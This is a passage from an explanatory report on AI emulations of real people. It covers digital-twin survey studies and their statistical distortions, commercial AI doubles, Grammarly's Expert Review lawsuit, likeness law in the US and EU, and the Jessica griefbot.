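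Both groups also predicted the answers without a language model, by training decision trees, a standard statistical method, on other participants' answers to the same question. Given survey answers and demographics, the trees matched 72.6% of the General Social Survey answers, almost exactly as many as Opus 5.5 matched when it also had the interviews. On the Columbia outcomes, the trees' correlation stayed below 0.29 even after training on 650 people. The twins did about as well as trees trained on 180 people, which is respectable given that the twins were given nobody's answers to the new questions.

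Both methods had difficulty predicting the Columbia outcomes from the records, and this is the best supported explanation for the gap. It is not conclusive, because 650 people is a small sample for a method that must learn from hundreds of questions, and a larger sample might have revealed more.

### Twins built from a German household panel

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, June 2026) reports much better results than the Columbia group's, using the same measures. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed the same households since 1984. The survey wasn't designed for making twins. The researchers wanted to know whether companies could make twins from the customer records and repeat surveys they already have.

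The study used 949 questions per person from the 2023 survey. Of these, 38 gave basic demographic facts, 728 were available for building the twins, and 183 served as the test. The study compared 60 set-ups, combining three small open models with different amounts and formats of information. The best accuracy was 78.8%, from Google's Gemma 4, and the best correlation across people was 0.590, from Alibaba's Qwen 3. Because these are the best results from 60 set-ups scored on the same test questions, they are probably slightly too high.

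Personal information also improved accuracy much more than in the Columbia study. In one set-up, Qwen 3 was 65 to 66% accurate without any information about the person, 70.6% with demographics and 76.2% with the full record. The full record added almost 11 percentage points, compared with 1.4 at Columbia.

More information kept helping, though three-quarters of the questions produced most of the gain. Choosing the questions on which people differed most worked no better than choosing at random. Having the model reason before it answered raised the correlation for Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 but barely changed their accuracy. Predictions were more accurate when the model was given the answers as a raw list than as a summary, because the summaries turned precise ratings into vague statements. The Columbia team's summaries, which had done as well as the full record, kept exact test scores.

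These results weaken two possible explanations for the Columbia study's poor scores. Kinzinger and Hartmann used a similar scoring rule, with partial credit for ordered and numerical answers, and their models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The researchers suggest that the German panel contains more information per question for telling people apart, but they did not test this.

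The choice of test questions probably explains at least as much. The researchers removed near-duplicates, then split the remaining questions from the same survey at random, so most test questions were closely related to some used to build the twin. Many are about a person's circumstances: about 22% cover migration and integration, 16% housing and household services, 15% employment and 12% income. Only about 4%, or seven questions, cover attitudes, values and personality. Answers about circumstances constrain one another. Someone who is retired and lives alone will answer dozens of questions about work and family in predictable ways, but knowing those facts doesn't help much in predicting whether the person would share a joke headline.

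| | Interview study | Columbia study | German panel study |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,052 | 1,784 | 500 |
| Personal data | Two-hour interview and survey answers | 500 survey answers | Up to 766 survey answers |
| Test questions | Established survey of attitudes | 19 new studies on varied topics | Random selection from the same survey |
| Main models | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen 3, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 |
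| Correlation across people | 0.64 for ordered options | 0.197 | Up to 0.590 |

The two studies with test questions close to the personal data got correlations about three times as high as the study that moved to new topics. The correlations are not strictly comparable, because the interview study used a different formula. None of the three studies isolated the effect of this closeness by keeping the people, model and scoring the same and varying only how closely the test questions resembled the personal data.

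## Why simulated individuals resemble the average and the stereotype

Peng and colleagues sorted the Columbia twins' errors into five distortions. The twins stayed too close to the model's default answers, relied on demographic stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, expressed opinions their human counterparts did not share, and behaved too rationally. The first distortion has a simple statistical explanation, which also partly accounts for the other four.

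### Shrinking towards the default

The standard formula for combining an initial guess with new evidence makes Peng and colleagues' Bayesian account concrete:

s = (1 − w)d + we

Here d is the model's default answer, e is the answer that the evidence about the person points to, and s is the simulated answer. The weight on the person, w, normally lies between 0 and 1. If both sources of uncertainty are bell-shaped, the best weight is

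w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of the model's default answers and σ² is the variance of the errors in the evidence. A model whose default answers hardly vary therefore gives little weight to what it learns about anyone. Language models don't calculate this formula, but their answers can behave as if they did.

Suppose three people rate their trust in their neighbours from 1 to 7. Their answers are 2, 4 and 6, the model's default answer is 5, and the evidence about each person points to exactly the right answer.

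| Weight on the person | Person who answers 2 | Person who answers 4 | Person who answers 6 | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 2.75 | 4.25 | 5.75 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 4.25 | 4.75 | 5.25 | 1 |

With a weight of 0.25, the differences between people shrink to a quarter of their real size. If the survey accepts only whole numbers, the recorded answers would be 4, 5 and 5, so two of the three people would have the same answer. The group's average moves from 4 to 4.75, and the largest error falls on the person furthest from the default.

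A low weight isn't always a mistake, because when there is little evidence about someone, the best guess is close to the average. If an ideal forecaster minimizes squared error, the standard deviation of its guesses is r times that of the real answers, where r is the correlation between the guesses and the answers. At the Columbia twins' average correlation of 0.197, its guesses would vary only about a fifth as much as people's answers do. This is fine for predicting one person, but a simulated crowd needs the full spread to disagree as much as a real one, and an imperfect emulation can't both minimize squared error and reproduce that spread. An ideal forecaster's guesses would also shrink towards the real average, whereas the twins' answers shrank towards the model's idea of it.

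### How far the Columbia twins moved

The twins varied less than the people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues also measured how far each twin's answer was from three other answers, after rescaling every question to run from 0 to 1.

| Twin compared with | Average distance |
|---|---|
| The real person | 0.252 |
| The generic simulation | 0.175 |
| The demographic simulation | 0.132 |

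The twins were closer to a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person. But the study's accuracy figures suggest that a low weight was only part of the problem. The generic simulation had an accuracy of 0.734, so it was on average 0.266 from the real person. If the twins had moved 0.175 from there straight towards the person, as in the worked example, they would have ended up only about 0.09 away. Instead they were 0.252 away, hardly closer than the generic simulation. Some of this movement was random, because the twins ran at a temperature of 0.7, but much of the rest must have been in the wrong direction. The model had misjudged what the records implied about the new questions, and giving more weight to those misjudgements would have made its answers worse.

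*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern among AI agents that people helped design to represent them. The agents' answers were more alike than the people's. The agents' answers also matched the person's more closely on questions where the description of the person mattered less, presumably because the model's default answer was already right.

### Averaging, stereotyping and caricature

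Researchers often describe all simulated people as flat or stereotyped, which lumps together three separate faults. A 60-year-old Republican farmer might tell an interviewer that she composts and looks after her soil, and rate her worry about climate change as 5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

An emulation that averages gives the model's default answer, say 4. One that stereotypes her answers 2, because the model associates that answer with older Republican farmers. One that caricatures her treats her compost heap as a sign of environmental activism and answers 7. In the formula, averaging means the weight is too low, and caricature means it is above 1, which exaggerates her real difference from the default. In stereotyping, e is wrong because it describes her group instead of her.

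Averaging makes everyone in a simulated sample too alike. Stereotyping makes members of a group too similar and the groups too different. Caricature makes individuals too different from one another. Two of these faults can cancel out and give a sample the right overall spread.

Early research looked at how models simulate groups. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines text that a model writes as a member of a group as caricature if it is distinguishable from the model's default writing and exaggerates the group's supposed characteristics. By this definition, GPT-4 was especially prone to caricaturing political and marginalised groups. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) showed that models prompted with a demographic identity misportray the group and flatten the variety within it. Both papers tested prompts that name a group, so only newer studies can show whether a long record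 of one individual would solve the problem.

The Columbia twins were closest to the demographic simulations, but this is limited evidence of stereotyping because the two share a model, a default answer and 14 demographic facts, so they would be close even without it. A better test is whether simulated opinions follow group membership more closely than real ones do. In Park and colleagues' study, the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 for the participants and 0.57 for demographic simulations, which is clear stereotyping. Real demographic differences are often small. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which demographic facts usually explained less than 10% of the variation in how people label texts.

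There is less evidence about caricature of individuals. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* examined how strongly answers to each question in a personality questionnaire correlate with answers to the other questions about the same trait. On one questionnaire, this correlation differed between twins and people for more than half of the questions, and it was often stronger in the twins. A twin of an anxious person may therefore give anxious answers more consistently than the person does. On a second questionnaire, fewer than half of the questions differed, mainly when the twins had little information. DigiDan also caricatured Dennett's style by overusing his typical phrases.

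### Uneven accuracy and unshared opinions

The Columbia twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data represents some of these groups better. Shrinkage may also explain part of the pattern, since a twin that answers near the middle of a scale will be closer to people with moderate views, regardless of what it knows about them.

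In the interview study, when the model simulated people from their demographics, its accuracy on the General Social Survey differed by 6.9 percentage points between the education groups it predicted best and worst. The gap fell to 2.7 points when the model had each person's interview and survey answers. The participants' own consistency differed by 3.5 points between education groups, so the remaining gap may not be due to the model. The richer data also narrowed the gaps by income and political ideology, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

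Some of the Columbia twins' opinions differed systematically from those of the people they represented. The twins were more likely to believe that others are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They were also friendlier to technology, accepting hiring by algorithm more readily and finding targeted advertising less intrusive, but they reported using Netflix and TikTok less. When judging creativity, they rated ideas lower for having come from humans. Peng and colleagues call these biases ideological, though they are not simply left or right. Park and colleagues tested for partisan bias on 92 questions and found almost none. Their demographic simulations leaned 0.03 standard deviations towards liberal answers, and those using richer data leaned 0.01 towards conservative answers.

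The twins seem to have drawn on a default that is more trusting and more relaxed about technology than the American public. Averaging alone can't explain this lean, because it wouldn't shift the group's overall answers if the default matched the average person.

### Knowing too much and choosing too well

One of the two errors called hyper-rationality is that a simulation shows knowledge the person lacks. In the two Columbia studies that asked questions with objectively correct answers, the simulated twins tended to answer all of them correctly.

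The other error is that the twins reason better than people do. They showed stronger intuition about quantities and were more likely to choose what they watched online in order to influence future recommendations. They also did not show the compromise effect, people's tendency to favour a middle option over two extremes.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* repeated the original panel's 16 experiments on errors of judgment with six newer or different models. Each model reproduced between 5 and 11 of the human effects. In one experiment, participants bet on repeated events where one outcome was more likely than the other. The best strategy is to bet on the more likely outcome every time, but many people divide their bets roughly in proportion to the odds. Only 30% of the human participants chose the best strategy, but all the models did. In the vaccine experiment, about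 45% of people refuse, but the refusal rate among twins from five of the models was between 0.2% and 9.4%.

The models were more likely to share human errors that come from a story's wording. In a well-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken graduate who cares about social justice, and judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This can't be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A model trained on text presumably makes the same mistake because "feminist" fits the description.

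People make many of these errors because their attention, time and effort are limited. Telling a model about someone's life doesn't give it those limits, which may be why more personal data has not helped.

### The same faults with richer data

Park and colleagues tested their emulations for eight statistical distortions that earlier research had reported. The table compares demographic simulations with emulations built from interviews and survey answers.

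| Distortion | Demographic simulation | Interview and survey answers | Real people | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Variance compression: standard deviation relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Wrong mix of answers, in steps between options | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Answers too closely linked: average correlation between questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
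| Attitudes reduced to one dimension: share of variation it explains | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Ideological sorting: average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Inflated experimental effects, as a multiple of the real effect | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality: lean towards the choice that earns most | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median share of the gap closed was 53.5%. Seven distortions shrank by about half or a little more, but none disappeared, and hyper-rationality did not improve. In the economic games, emulations given the survey answers, with or without the interview, tracked individuals' choices less closely than demographic simulations did.

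Compressed variance makes experimental effects look larger. Cohen's d divides the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, so a standard deviation 0.70 times the real one would inflate d by a factor of about 1.4 even if the difference were exactly right. Most of the 8.2-fold inflation must therefore come from simulated people responding too strongly to the treatment. A researcher who used these results to choose a sample size would recruit far too few participants.

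Park and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' records and answers. This closed a median of 69% of the gap, compared with 28% when the training used only demographic facts. In the economic choices, fine-tuning replaced the lean towards earnings with the opposite error, contributing too much to others, so the choices were no more human than before. Fine-tuning also requires other people's answers to the questions under study, so it can't help with a question nobody has answered yet.

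Park and colleagues tested whether emulations of 200 participants resembled the individuals by checking whether each one agreed more often with that person or with a generic simulation.

| | Agreement with the generic simulation | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic simulation | 75% | 61% |
| Interview and survey answers | 64% | 73% |

The participants agreed with their own earlier answers 80% of the time, so the emulations with rich data passed the test that the Columbia twins had failed. These emulations also agreed with the person more often than with a demographic simulation, though only by 3.6 percentage points. Emulations built from a short paragraph that participants had written about themselves agreed more often with the demographic simulation, by 15.6 points.

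The main change since the early work on groups is that a long personal record can now substantially reduce both averaging and stereotyping, at least when the questions are close to what the record covers.

### Good averages and poor individual fit

On personality questionnaires, a model can have a fairly low average error and still match individuals poorly. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models answer a 60-question personality test as each person. The test scores five traits from 1 to 5.

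GPT-4's average error on openness, the trait of curiosity and interest in new ideas, was 0.50 points. Random draws from the scores of a large population had an average error of 0.68. But the average concealed large differences:

| Real openness score | GPT-4's average error |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of people | about 1.1 |
| Middle half | about 0.4 |
| Highest quarter | about 0.2 |

One would expect this from a model that gives nearly everyone a fairly high score. Such a model looks accurate because most people in the sample did score high, but it misrepresents those who didn't. Random draws are also an easy baseline to beat, since for bell-shaped scores their error is about 1.4 times that of giving everyone the average.

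A better comparison is GPT-4 with no information about the person. Its error on openness was then 0.58, so the posts helped a little. But two of the small open models, Gemma and Llama, had an error of 0.47 without posts, better than GPT-4 with them. Across all traits and models, the posts helped in some cases and not in others, and longer texts did not reliably improve the predictions.

Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models each person's true scores on the five traits, so the models didn't have to infer personality from posts. Only GPT-4 used the scores convincingly, mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. The other models often stayed near their usual answers even for people with very high or very low scores. In terms of the formula, they gave too little weight to perfect evidence. The sample was small, and all four models are old. Newer ones may do better.

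Park and colleagues found a better fit when they used Claude Opus 5.5 and gave it more information. On a similar five-point scale, simulations based on demographics had an average error of 0.65, the same as predicting the sample's average for every participant. With the interview and survey answers, the error fell to 0.47. The participants' own two attempts differed by an average of 0.30.

Stretching simulated answers to match the spread of real ones doesn't solve the problem. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* reshaped the twins' answers until their distribution resembled people's, and the correlations across people fell. The right number of twins then gave extreme answers, but often not the twins of the people who had given them. Correcting the twins' errors with a sample of real answers worked better for individual profiles and for links between traits, but hardly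 changed the correlations across people.

### Suspected causes

One suspected cause is post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Pretraining teaches a model to match the full variety of human text. Instruction tuning and human feedback then teach it to give a single good answer, which would narrow its default answers and make evidence about a person less able to change them.

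The most direct evidence comes from *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026), which compared versions of one model at different stages of post-training. Each version answered World Values Survey questions as people in twelve countries, using descriptions of about 60 words. The table shows the standard deviation of the models' answers relative to that of real people's answers.

| Stage | Relative spread | Exact matches |
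|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B after pretraining | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After instruction tuning | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After training on preferences | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| Final model | 0.60 | 50.6% |

Instruction tuning removed half of the spread and barely improved accuracy. Raising the temperature did not restore the spread. In a model further trained on survey answers, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the relative spread only from 0.50 to 0.51.

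This is good evidence that post-training reduces the spread of answers, but not that the original spread was right. The pretrained model's answers varied more than people's and were, on average, further from the individuals' answers than the later versions' were, so some of the variety was probably noise. The pretrained model also needed a differently formatted prompt because it had no chat training.

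*SimBench* (2025) compared 13 pairs of models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on its scale for questions where people mostly agreed, and lowered them where people were most divided. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) is less relevant because it used factual questions, on which giving the same answer each time is usually good. When a model answered each of 200 questions ten times, the pretrained version gave about nine different answers on average and the tuned version fewer than four.

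Training data may be another cause. If most text about a subject expresses the same few views, the model's default will reflect them even without post-training. Peng and colleagues mention this possibility and the hidden instructions that companies give their models, but they tested neither and did not vary post-training.

Training for accuracy can also reduce the spread of answers. When Ziaei fine-tuned a model on survey answers, exact matches rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the relative spread fell from 0.64 to 0.50. For Nigeria it fell to 0.11, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for the Western countries. Predicting each country's most common answer to every question would have scored 63.2% with no spread, so a model with only a short description of each person gains accuracy by making its answers more uniform. Park and colleagues' fine-tuning instead restored some of the spread, perhaps because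 their two-hour interviews gave the model more information for distinguishing people than Ziaei's 60-word descriptions did. The two studies also used different models and surveys, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

Compression also varies between models, and none of these explanations predicts how. Park and colleagues found little compression in demographic simulations by GPT-4o, an older model than Claude Opus 5.5. However, Ziaei measured a relative spread of only 0.58 for GPT-4o on the World Values Survey.

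Post-training may also cause hyper-rationality, since it rewards correct and sensible answers. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* gives two other possible explanations. Models tend to favour the most probable text, and when asked about a real fact, such as the number of African countries, they may recall the answer instead of guessing as a person would. The paper proposes separating these explanations by comparing models before and after each stage of training, and by replacing real facts with invented ones that the model can't know.

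## AI doubles of living people

An AI double is an emulation of a living person offered to others as a product or stand-in. A double is meant for conversation, whereas researchers use a digital twin to predict survey answers. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double*, a reprinted New York Times article, describes several doubles in use in 2026. An executive coach refers people who can't afford her fee to her double. A retail analyst charges $30 a month for conversations with his, and students at Harvard Business School practise sales pitches on video doubles of their professors.

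### How builders make a double

The owner first gathers material. Public doubles draw mostly on podcasts, books, newsletters and posts, and workplace doubles may add emails, chat messages and internal documents. Adam Dorrell, who runs the software company CustomerGauge, gave his double about two million words, nearly as much text as the three million tokens behind DigiDan. Private messages can show things that interviews don't, such as how a manager turns down a request, but they also contain the words of other people, who may not have agreed to this use. If a double uses one executive's correspondence to answer questions from a whole company, the builder also has to control which documents it uses to answer each person, or it may reveal one colleague's affairs to another.

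The builder then connects the material to a language model through prompting, retrieval or fine-tuning. Prompting and retrieval let the owner add new material, such as last week's podcast, at any time. Some start-ups do this work for the owner. Delphi, for example, turns a person's content and instructions into a chatbot that writes and speaks.

A separate program clones the person's voice, typically by turning recordings into a list of numbers that captures how the person sounds. A speech synthesiser uses this list to read the chatbot's text aloud. HeyGen and Synthesia sell video avatars that copy a person's appearance. A good voice can make a double seem more faithful than it is, because the voice doesn't affect whether the person would have given the same answers.

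Finally, the builder limits what the double may say. The simplest way is to put instructions in the prompt, though models sometimes ignore them. A stricter design runs each draft answer through a filter before the user sees it.

### Four doubles and the claims made for them

Lenny Rachitsky hosts a podcast on product management and writes a newsletter with more than 1.2 million subscribers. His double, Lennybot, runs on Delphi and has about 100 conversations a day, some with people Rachitsky has told to ask it instead of him. Dara Ladjevardian, Delphi's chief executive, calls such a double a "new kind of artefact of your mind" and compares it to a book or a painting. This is a modest claim, because people don't expect a book to answer questions its author never considered.

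The New York Times reporter phoned Lennybot for advice on starting a peanut brittle company. A voice much like Rachitsky's asked who the target customer was and, when the reporter said children, replied that the real customer was their parents. The advice is sensible, but any good chatbot could have given it, and the article doesn't compare it with what Rachitsky would have said. Rachitsky is pleased with Lennybot, but he advises Delphi.

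Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of Circle, which issues digital currency tied to the value of ordinary money, built his double with Claude from his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. At first it helped him write drafts. He was so impressed by how well it captured his thinking and writing that he opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can try out ideas on it before bringing them to him. He calls it the "Jeremy Allaire skill". "Skill" is Anthropic's term for a package of instructions and files that Claude loads when needed, so the double probably works without fine-tuning.

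Employees who consult the double before meeting Allaire find out whether he agrees with it, but the article doesn't report how often he does. Even frequent agreement would be hard to interpret, because employees are likely to drop ideas that get a negative response from the double, and Allaire would then mostly see the rest.

Sam Kececi, a former Amazon engineer, makes the most ambitious claim, describing his product Sentience, launched on 26 March 2026, as "the digital version of you, but with perfect memory". It reads its owner's emails, Slack messages, notes and social media, and Kececi wants it eventually to act on the owner's behalf. A Fast Company reporter interviewed Kececi's own double before meeting him, then used Sentience for about a week. The reporter found it the most natural-sounding chatbot they had ever talked to and said it predicted their opinions on design news. Predicting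 opinions is more impressive than copying writing quirks, but it is much stronger evidence if the person writes down their opinion before seeing the prediction, because a plausible guess can shape the opinion it is supposed to match. A double with perfect memory would also differ from its owner, who forgets things, much as simulated survey respondents differ from real ones by knowing too much.

The fourth double imitates Karan Rajan, a doctor who makes popular health videos. Its maker, Talk2Me, builds doubles from thousands of hours of authorised recordings, along with vetted scripts, publications and interviews. The company claims to reproduce Rajan's cadence, vocabulary and way of making decisions, and says the double knows only what he has supplied. That last claim is doubtful because, if the product runs on a pretrained language model, as nearly all such chatbots do, it also retains what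 the model learned in pretraining.

Talk2Me's Guardian Layer filter is meant to stop the double from diagnosing or prescribing. When R&D World asked about a metabolic disorder, the double recommended a clinical workup and offered no diagnosis. The limit held in that one exchange, which is little evidence of how closely the double resembles Rajan. He would presumably diagnose a patient in his clinic, so the restriction makes the double less like him as a doctor, but it is sensible for a product that can't examine anyone.

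### Why an owner's praise is weak evidence

None of the accounts of these four doubles describes a blind test by colleagues, clients or the person copied. The main evidence is praise from the owner, the maker or a reporter. The Indian news agency IANS reported in November 2026 that the film-maker Ram Gopal Varma had said, without mentioning any check, that his double answers questions on any subject "exactly in my style and in my belief system".

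Owners know which answers the machine wrote, and many want it to work. They tend to ask about subjects they have often discussed, so the archive already contains the answer. Hearing their own favourite phrases may also win them over, although overusing a writer's phrases was probably one of DigiDan's faults. They rarely see how the same model would have answered without their documents. Allaire and Rachitsky are well enough known that a model given only their names might already imitate them fairly well.

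Users' reactions are not much better evidence of fidelity. Dorrell thought his double was "like magic", but it wasn't popular with the people he had built it for. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his double for student meetings, but the students wanted to meet him, and they might have wanted that even if the double had been a perfect copy.

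A proper test would take little work. Allaire could write answers to 20 questions from his staff before seeing what his double says, as Dennett did, and colleagues could then try to pick out his answer from each pair. A colleague who guessed would get ten right on average, and 15 or more only about 2% of the time. But a colleague who could recognise his answers 60% of the time would also score below 15 in about seven tests out of eight, so a low score from one judge would not show that the double was convincing. The test would need several judges, and it should include answers from Claude given only Allaire's name, to show how much his documents had added.

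### Grammarly's unauthorised experts

In August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly, whose parent company is now called Superhuman, launched Expert Review. The feature gave paying users comments on their drafts under the names of real writers, living and dead, including Stephen King and the technology journalist Kara Swisher. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* reports that the names also included Steven Pinker and much less famous academics, none of whom appear to have given permission.

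In March 2026 the investigative journalist Julia Angwin, one of the experts, sued. According to *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (Angwin, 2026), the software showed users the messages "finding experts to review your piece" and then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". Her name appeared beside comments such as "Sharpen the opening". Only users who clicked on a comment learned that it was "inspired" by her. A disclaimer on the support page said that the names implied no affiliation or endorsement.

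The comments seem to have had little to do with the people named. In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, Casey Newton, a technology journalist who was himself on the list, describes trying the tool on a colleague's article. He found the advice attributed to Swisher "nothing like" the edits she often gives him. The tool credited John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, with a suggestion to open with sensory imagery, which Newton considered too bland to need anyone's name. In the terms used for digital twins, the comments had almost no individuation. Angwin said her own double's edits were "making the sentences worse, more complex", as quoted in Legal Reader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over "Expert Review" AI Feature*.

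Like Allaire's, these judgments were not blind, and Angwin's lawsuit gives her a stake in the matter. But they are specific and come from people who know the real editing well. Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, has since conceded much the same. TechRadar's *The feature was not a good feature* takes its title from his remarks on a podcast.

Superhuman first offered to let experts opt out by email. On 11 March, the day Angwin filed her suit, Mehrotra apologised and the company disabled the feature. According to Observer's *Shishir Mehrotra's Push to Remake Grammarly Shows the Risks of A.I. Leadership* (2026), he also called the legal claims "without merit" and said a new version was in development. Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name the tool used without consent, and she estimates that this includes at least hundreds of people. The suit doesn't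 ask for a specific sum. The $5 million in news reports is the threshold for bringing this kind of class action in federal court. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists John G. Koeltl as the judge. He does not appear to have ruled yet.

Newton points out that anyone can have an ordinary chatbot edit a draft as he would, without his permission or any payment to him. He still thinks Grammarly behaved worse, because it chose the names and sold the result. That distinction also matters most in American law, which mainly restricts the commercial use of a person's identity.

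### Replica law in the United States and the EU

The United States has no federal law that gives people a general right over digital copies of themselves. Angwin counts at least 25 states with laws against using someone's name or image commercially without consent. The EU has no single right of this kind either, but its member states have their own laws on image and personality, and the EU adds rules on data and disclosure.

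| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Use of a living person's name, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent | In force |
| California Civil Code, section 3344, and common law | Commercial use of a person's name, likeness or identity without consent | In force |
| NO FAKES Act | Realistic digital copies of a person's voice or appearance without consent | Passed by a Senate committee, June 2026 |
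| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Any processing of a living person's data, which needs consent or another legal basis | In force |
| EU AI Act, transparency rules | Chatbots must identify themselves as AI, and deepfakes need a label | Applicable since August 2026 |

A company can't necessarily avoid the New York law by leaving out the person's name. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025), two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, allege that the company Lovo obtained recordings of their voices by saying it wanted them for research. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) explains that Lovo then sold clones of the voices under the invented names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. In an early ruling, a federal judge let the publicity, consumer protection and contract claims go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true. In October 2026, a California judge also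 let the radio presenter David Greene pursue a claim that Google had misappropriated his voice for an AI podcasting product, as Berg (2026) reported in *Google Can't Dodge Ex-NPR Host's AI Voice Misuse Suit*.

Copyright gives the person copied less protection. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) explains that the judge in the Lovo case held that copyright protects a recording but not the abstract qualities of a voice, so a new recording that only imitates the voice doesn't infringe. A double that writes new sentences in someone's manner is probably in a similar position. Courts are still working out the separate question of whether training a double on that person's books infringes. Fross Zelnick's *October 2026 FZLZ Minute* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defence from ROSS, a company that had trained a legal research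 tool on a competitor's copyrighted summaries. But that tool only returned passages from court opinions, while a double writes new text.

The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over copies of one's voice and appearance. People could license this right but not sell it during their lifetime, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Federal Act Would Protect Individuals Against AI-Generated Fakes*. Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice* describes a procedure for demanding that websites remove unauthorised copies, with exceptions for news, parody and criticism. The Senate committee approved the bill unanimously, but it does not appear to have advanced since.

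Even if it becomes law, the bill will probably not cover a product like Expert Review, which used only names and text. The bill defines a replica as a "highly realistic electronic representation" of someone's voice or visual likeness. The EU's definition of a deepfake also covers only images, audio and video. A text-only double in the EU would still have to make clear that it is a machine, and its maker would need a legal basis for using the person's data.

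### Who pays when a double is wrong

Expert Review is the clearest documented case of a double giving advice that the real person would not give. Angwin argues that the harm falls on her reputation. In her hypothetical example, a student who follows the advice and gets a bad grade may blame her. That student would also have paid for a famous editor's judgment and received something else.

People who agree to have a double knowingly accept the risk to their reputation, and can correct the double or shut it down. Whether they or the platform would have to compensate a misled user depends on their contracts and local law. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger misled about fares by its website's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company whose double misleads a customer may find it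 equally hard to avoid liability by blaming the software.

Inside a company, the people harmed by a double's mistakes are more likely to be employees. Someone at Circle might spend a month on a proposal that Allaire's double had encouraged, then learn that Allaire dislikes it. Circle could tell its staff that the double's answers are not his decisions, but employees would then have less reason to consult it.

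## Chatbots that imitate the dead

A griefbot is a chatbot that imitates a person who has died. Joshua Barbeau, a 33-year-old freelance writer living near Toronto, made the best-known one in September 2020. It imitated his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died of liver disease in 2012, aged 23. Fagone (2021) told the story in *The Jessica Simulation*, published in the San Francisco Chronicle, using transcripts that Barbeau had saved and that Fagone checked against the chatbot website's records.

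### The Jessica simulation

Barbeau used Project December, a website by the game designer Jason Rohrer that ran on GPT-3, the model behind DigiDan. *The Simulation of Jessica*, Nieman Storyboard's annotated reprint of the story, describes how the site asked for a sample of something the bot might say and a paragraph introducing the conversation. Barbeau chose a few of Pereira's old texts and Facebook messages in about a minute, then spent an hour on the paragraph. It gave her dates of birth and death, mentioned her belief in astrology and numerology, and explained that "grief-stricken Joshua" was talking to her ghost. Barbeau's material would probably have fitted on a page, compared with three million tokens of training text for DigiDan.

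The site added every new message to this text, so the bot could also draw on whatever Barbeau told it during the chat. For everything else, it relied on GPT-3's general knowledge of how people write to someone they love. The bot said it didn't like magic, which Pereira had adored. When Barbeau told it that Pereira's father had died, it said it had talked to him the day before. It called her sister "our daughter", and when he asked about her childhood nicknames, it invented three, including "General Skankapop".

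Some of the bot's apparent knowledge came from Barbeau. Fagone writes that the bot gave accurate details about the couple's walks in Ottawa that Barbeau hadn't programmed in. But in the transcript, Barbeau is the first to mention that Pereira loved walking and listened to the rapper DMX. The bot then agrees that it loved walking and adds another rapper, Tupac. GPT-3 could have connected DMX with Tupac without any information about Pereira.

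Barbeau still found the bot convincing, partly because it shared Pereira's habit of undercutting a serious remark with a joke or a tongue-out face. It also answered him, whereas when a grief therapist had asked him to write letters to Pereira, he had found it hard to believe that she was receiving them. The bot's mistakes reminded him of her confusion in the last weeks of her illness, so even a bad answer did almost nothing to make it less convincing.

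Fagone suggests that Barbeau may have unconsciously prompted the bot to give the answers he wanted, though Fagone thinks the evidence is mixed. Pereira's sister Amanda recognised Pereira's texting style and "bubbly personality" in the transcript. This is better evidence than Barbeau's own reaction, but Amanda knew the transcript came from a chatbot. Another user tried the same thing with a dead relative and reported less impressive replies.

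### Current services and what they need

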